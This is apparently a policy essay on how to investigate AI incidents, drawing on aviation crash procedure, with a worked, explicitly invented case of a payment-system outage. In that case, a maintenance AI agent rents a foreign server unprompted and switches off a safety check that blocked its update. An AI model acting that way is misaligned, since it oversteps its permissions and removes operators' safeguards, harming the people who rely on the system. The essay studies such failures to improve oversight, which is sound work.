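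A rule requiring the companies involved to keep quiet does not work. The threat of exclusion from an investigation is weak, because an AI developer already has the logs and may prefer to talk, as Tesla did in 2018. Silence would also have harmed Hugging Face, which learned what had attacked it only because OpenAI spoke.

Investigators need legal power over the evidence more than they need silence. The amended AI Act gives the AI Office some of this power, for systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The Office can order a company to keep data and documents, explain its system and admit inspectors, and can fine it for misleading answers. Daily penalties for refusing to cooperate can reach 5 per cent of average daily turnover. But the Office has these powers to check whether a company is obeying the Act, which is a narrower task than finding out why something went wrong.

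Article 73 also contains a version of the aviation rule against moving wreckage. A provider must inform the authorities before altering its system in a way that could affect a later finding of cause. This need not stop a developer from fixing a dangerous model that is still running elsewhere, because it can store a copy of the version involved, with its settings and tools, and then repair or withdraw the one in use. Developers have little excuse for losing the original, since they can copy it, which crash investigators cannot do with wreckage.

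### Notices, leads and reports

The aviation rule that transfers best to AI incidents is giving private notice when an attack is suspected, partly because attackers never see the notice. In an AI incident, the notice should also go to the developer, with a request to preserve its logs, and to other operators running the same model.

The deadlines in the AI laws are much too long for this, since ICAO's model procedure takes three hours and the Binance thieves needed only about 20 minutes. The American rules that require electricity reports based on the size of a failure are a better model. A similar AI rule would apply when an essential service failed for a set number of customers while an AI system had permission to change it. The operator would report the failure within an hour, without having to decide whether the AI was to blame.

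The written test for changing the lead agency would need revising. An AI agent that steals a password and enters a company's network leaves evidence that looks like an intentional crime, so under the American wording for air crashes the police would lead almost every inquiry into an agent. A better test would be whether the evidence reasonably indicates that a person directed the act. Until it does, the regulator of the affected industry could lead, with the police taking part from the first day, as the FBI did after the November air traffic failure. The public would then have less reason to see a change of lead as an accusation. Whatever the wording, the developer should not lead an inquiry into its own model.

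A factual report at 30 days is worth copying, but somebody has to save the evidence much earlier, because the developer may have deleted the prompts before the 30 days are up. The report should give the model version, its task and permissions, a timeline, and the relevant records and who holds them. If the report uses the model's reasoning, it should include enough of it for readers to judge, since India's investigators caused trouble by paraphrasing a single cockpit exchange. Technical details that would help an attacker can go to other operators privately.

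Anniversary statements are too infrequent for an AI incident. Within a year the developer may have replaced the model several times, and other companies will have repeated the mistake or avoided it by luck. The EU code's four-week updates are a better interval, and a short public version could accompany each one. It need only list what investigators have checked since the last update and what they still have to check.

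### Proposals for an AI accident investigator

Several researchers have proposed something like an NTSB for AI. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a National Algorithms Safety Board that would review important algorithms before use, monitor them and investigate failures. The following year Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of a flight recorder. For AI agents, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2025) listed the activity logs, system documentation and information about tools that an investigator would need. Without such records, a board would have to rely on the developer's account. Somani and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting and protected ways for developers' employees to raise concerns. Those measures would bring more incidents to light, but someone would still have to work out what caused them.

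The US Cyber Safety Review Board, set up after a 2021 executive order, was meant to investigate cyberattacks the way the NTSB investigates crashes. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from breaking into senior officials' email, and it bluntly criticised the company's security culture. So an official board can publish an unwelcome finding about a powerful company without showing attackers how to carry out similar intrusions.

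But the board had no power to compel evidence, and critics complained that some of its members worked for companies with an interest in the results. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An AI investigator that exists only by executive order could end the same way, which is a good reason to create one by statute.

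A more basic objection is that AI is too general a technology for one investigator. A payments regulator already knows what a payment system should do, while an AI board would have to learn it during the emergency. The NTSB investigated Tesla's Autopilot without help from an AI agency. This is a strong objection to a board that takes over every case, but not to specialists whom other agencies can borrow.

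Critics can also say that the people who understand a new model best work for its developer. The NTSB manages the same problem with new aircraft, but managing it will be harder with AI because models change within months and few independent experts have worked on the latest ones. Developers may resist for fear of lawsuits. American law already bars claimants from using NTSB reports in suits for damages, and Congress could extend the same protection to an AI investigator's reports.

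The hardest objection is that there may be no single cause, since a model may break a rule in eight replays out of ten and obey it in the other two. An investigator could still report that rate and the permissions that allowed the model to do harm. Companies could act on these findings even if nobody ever explained the model's behavior.

On balance, the best first step is a small team that has a legal right to copy a developer's records and lends the copies to the lead agency. It would cost much less than a full board and would deal with the worst weakness in the present rules.

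### A payment system stops at ten in the morning

Suppose that at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday a payment system serving four million people stops approving card payments and transfers. AI agents have been installing a routine update since 9 a.m. The operator runs them on a model from an outside developer. Under a plan agreed beforehand, one official at the central bank speaks about the cause. The case and all its numbers are invented, and the probabilities develop like this:

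| Time | Outside attack | Agent acted unprompted | Ordinary fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 10% | 25% | 65% |
| Hour 6 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Day 3 | 7% | 56% | 37% |
| Day 30 | 1% | 96% | 3% |

In the first hour, the only evidence is the failure itself, so the figures come from past outages and from the fact that agents were at work. In the earlier loss table, the expected harm is 6 for saying "accident" and 5.5 for leaving the cause open. Leaving it open is therefore slightly better, and "accident" would not tell anyone which kind of accident it was.

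The operator pauses the agents, copies their logs and settings, and starts its backup system. It asks the developer to preserve its own records and to say who else is using the same version for similar work. The central bank privately warns the security service and the financial regulator, giving the cause as unknown. Its official says:

"Card payments and transfers have been down across the region since 10 a.m., but cash machines are working. We do not know the cause, and we will give the next update at noon."

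The AI laws would do little to produce these warnings, because nobody has been hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion, and a disruption that ends the same day is hardly "irreversible". In the EU, banks would have to notify their supervisors under separate financial rules, which require a first notice of a major computer incident within a day, whatever the cause.

At hour 6, engineers find that somebody used a maintenance account from an unfamiliar foreign address at 9:20 a.m. Suppose such a log-in appears in 60 per cent of attacks, 5 per cent of ordinary faults and 20 per cent of cases where an agent acts on its own, since agents sometimes work through rented servers. Of 1,000 failures like this one, 100 would be attacks, 250 would be agent cases and 650 would be faults. The log-in would appear in 60 of the attacks, 50 of the agent cases and about 33 of the faults, so attacks would make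 up about 42 per cent of the failures that show it.

The finance minister wants to announce a cyberattack. At 42 per cent, the expected harm of doing so is 58, against about 7 for leaving the cause open, so the official refuses. The possibility of an attack still justifies action. The operator cancels the account's password, the police open an inquiry, and other payment companies get a private warning to look for the same address. The developer asks customers who use this version on financial systems to require human approval for every change. Those steps would help against an intruder or a misbehaving agent. The official says:

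"Payments are working again, and the police are investigating because an outsider logged in to the maintenance system before the failure. We do not know whether the log-in caused the failure, and we will report again at 8 p.m."

The word "outsider" is a mistake because the logs show only an unfamiliar address. The official guessed who was behind it, as the analysts did with the Illinois water pump.

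On day 3, the developer's records show that one of the maintenance agents rented a server abroad and logged in through it, with no instructions from anyone outside the company. A hijacked agent could have left similar records if the hijacker hid the instructions well, so suppose this evidence is only ten times as likely without an attack as with one. The probability of an attack then drops to 7 per cent. The evidence is fairly credible because it implicates the developer's own product, but the central bank has independent engineers check the records against the operator's logs.

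An attack is now below the lower threshold of about 9 per cent, so the bank can say that one is unlikely. It still can't choose between the agent and a fault, since 56 per cent is nowhere near 90. The agents stay paused, and the developer's other customers keep the human approvals. Before the announcement, the bank telephones the police, the payment companies and the government of the country where the server was, because all of them acted on the first version or heard of it. Then the same official goes back on the same news programmes:

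"On Tuesday I said that an outsider had logged in before the failure. I was wrong. The developer's records show that the login came from one of the operator's own AI agents, using a server abroad. An attack now looks unlikely, but we do not yet know whether the agent or a fault in the update stopped the payments."

By day 30, engineers have found that the agent switched off a check that was blocking its update. They rebuild the system and install the update repeatedly, and payments fail every time with the check off and never with it on. This test is more reliable than asking the model to repeat its behaviour, because it examines the payment software. Suppose these findings together are 20 times as likely if the agent's act caused the failure as if an ordinary fault did, and ten times as likely as if an attacker did. The probability that the agent caused the failure then rises to 96 per cent,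 which is enough to name it.

The operator limits what agents can switch off, and the developer starts testing its newer models for the same behaviour. The central bank publishes a factual report but leaves out how the agent got past the check, which it gives privately to other payment companies. Its official says:

"An AI agent stopped the payments by switching off a safety check. Nobody had told it to do this, but the operator's settings allowed it. Our report today gives the full timeline. We have held back the technical details while other companies fix their systems, and we will publish them in 60 days."

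The statement mentions the settings because they are part of the cause. If it left them out, the public would hear about a rogue AI, and the operator would avoid a fair question about why a maintenance agent could switch off that check.
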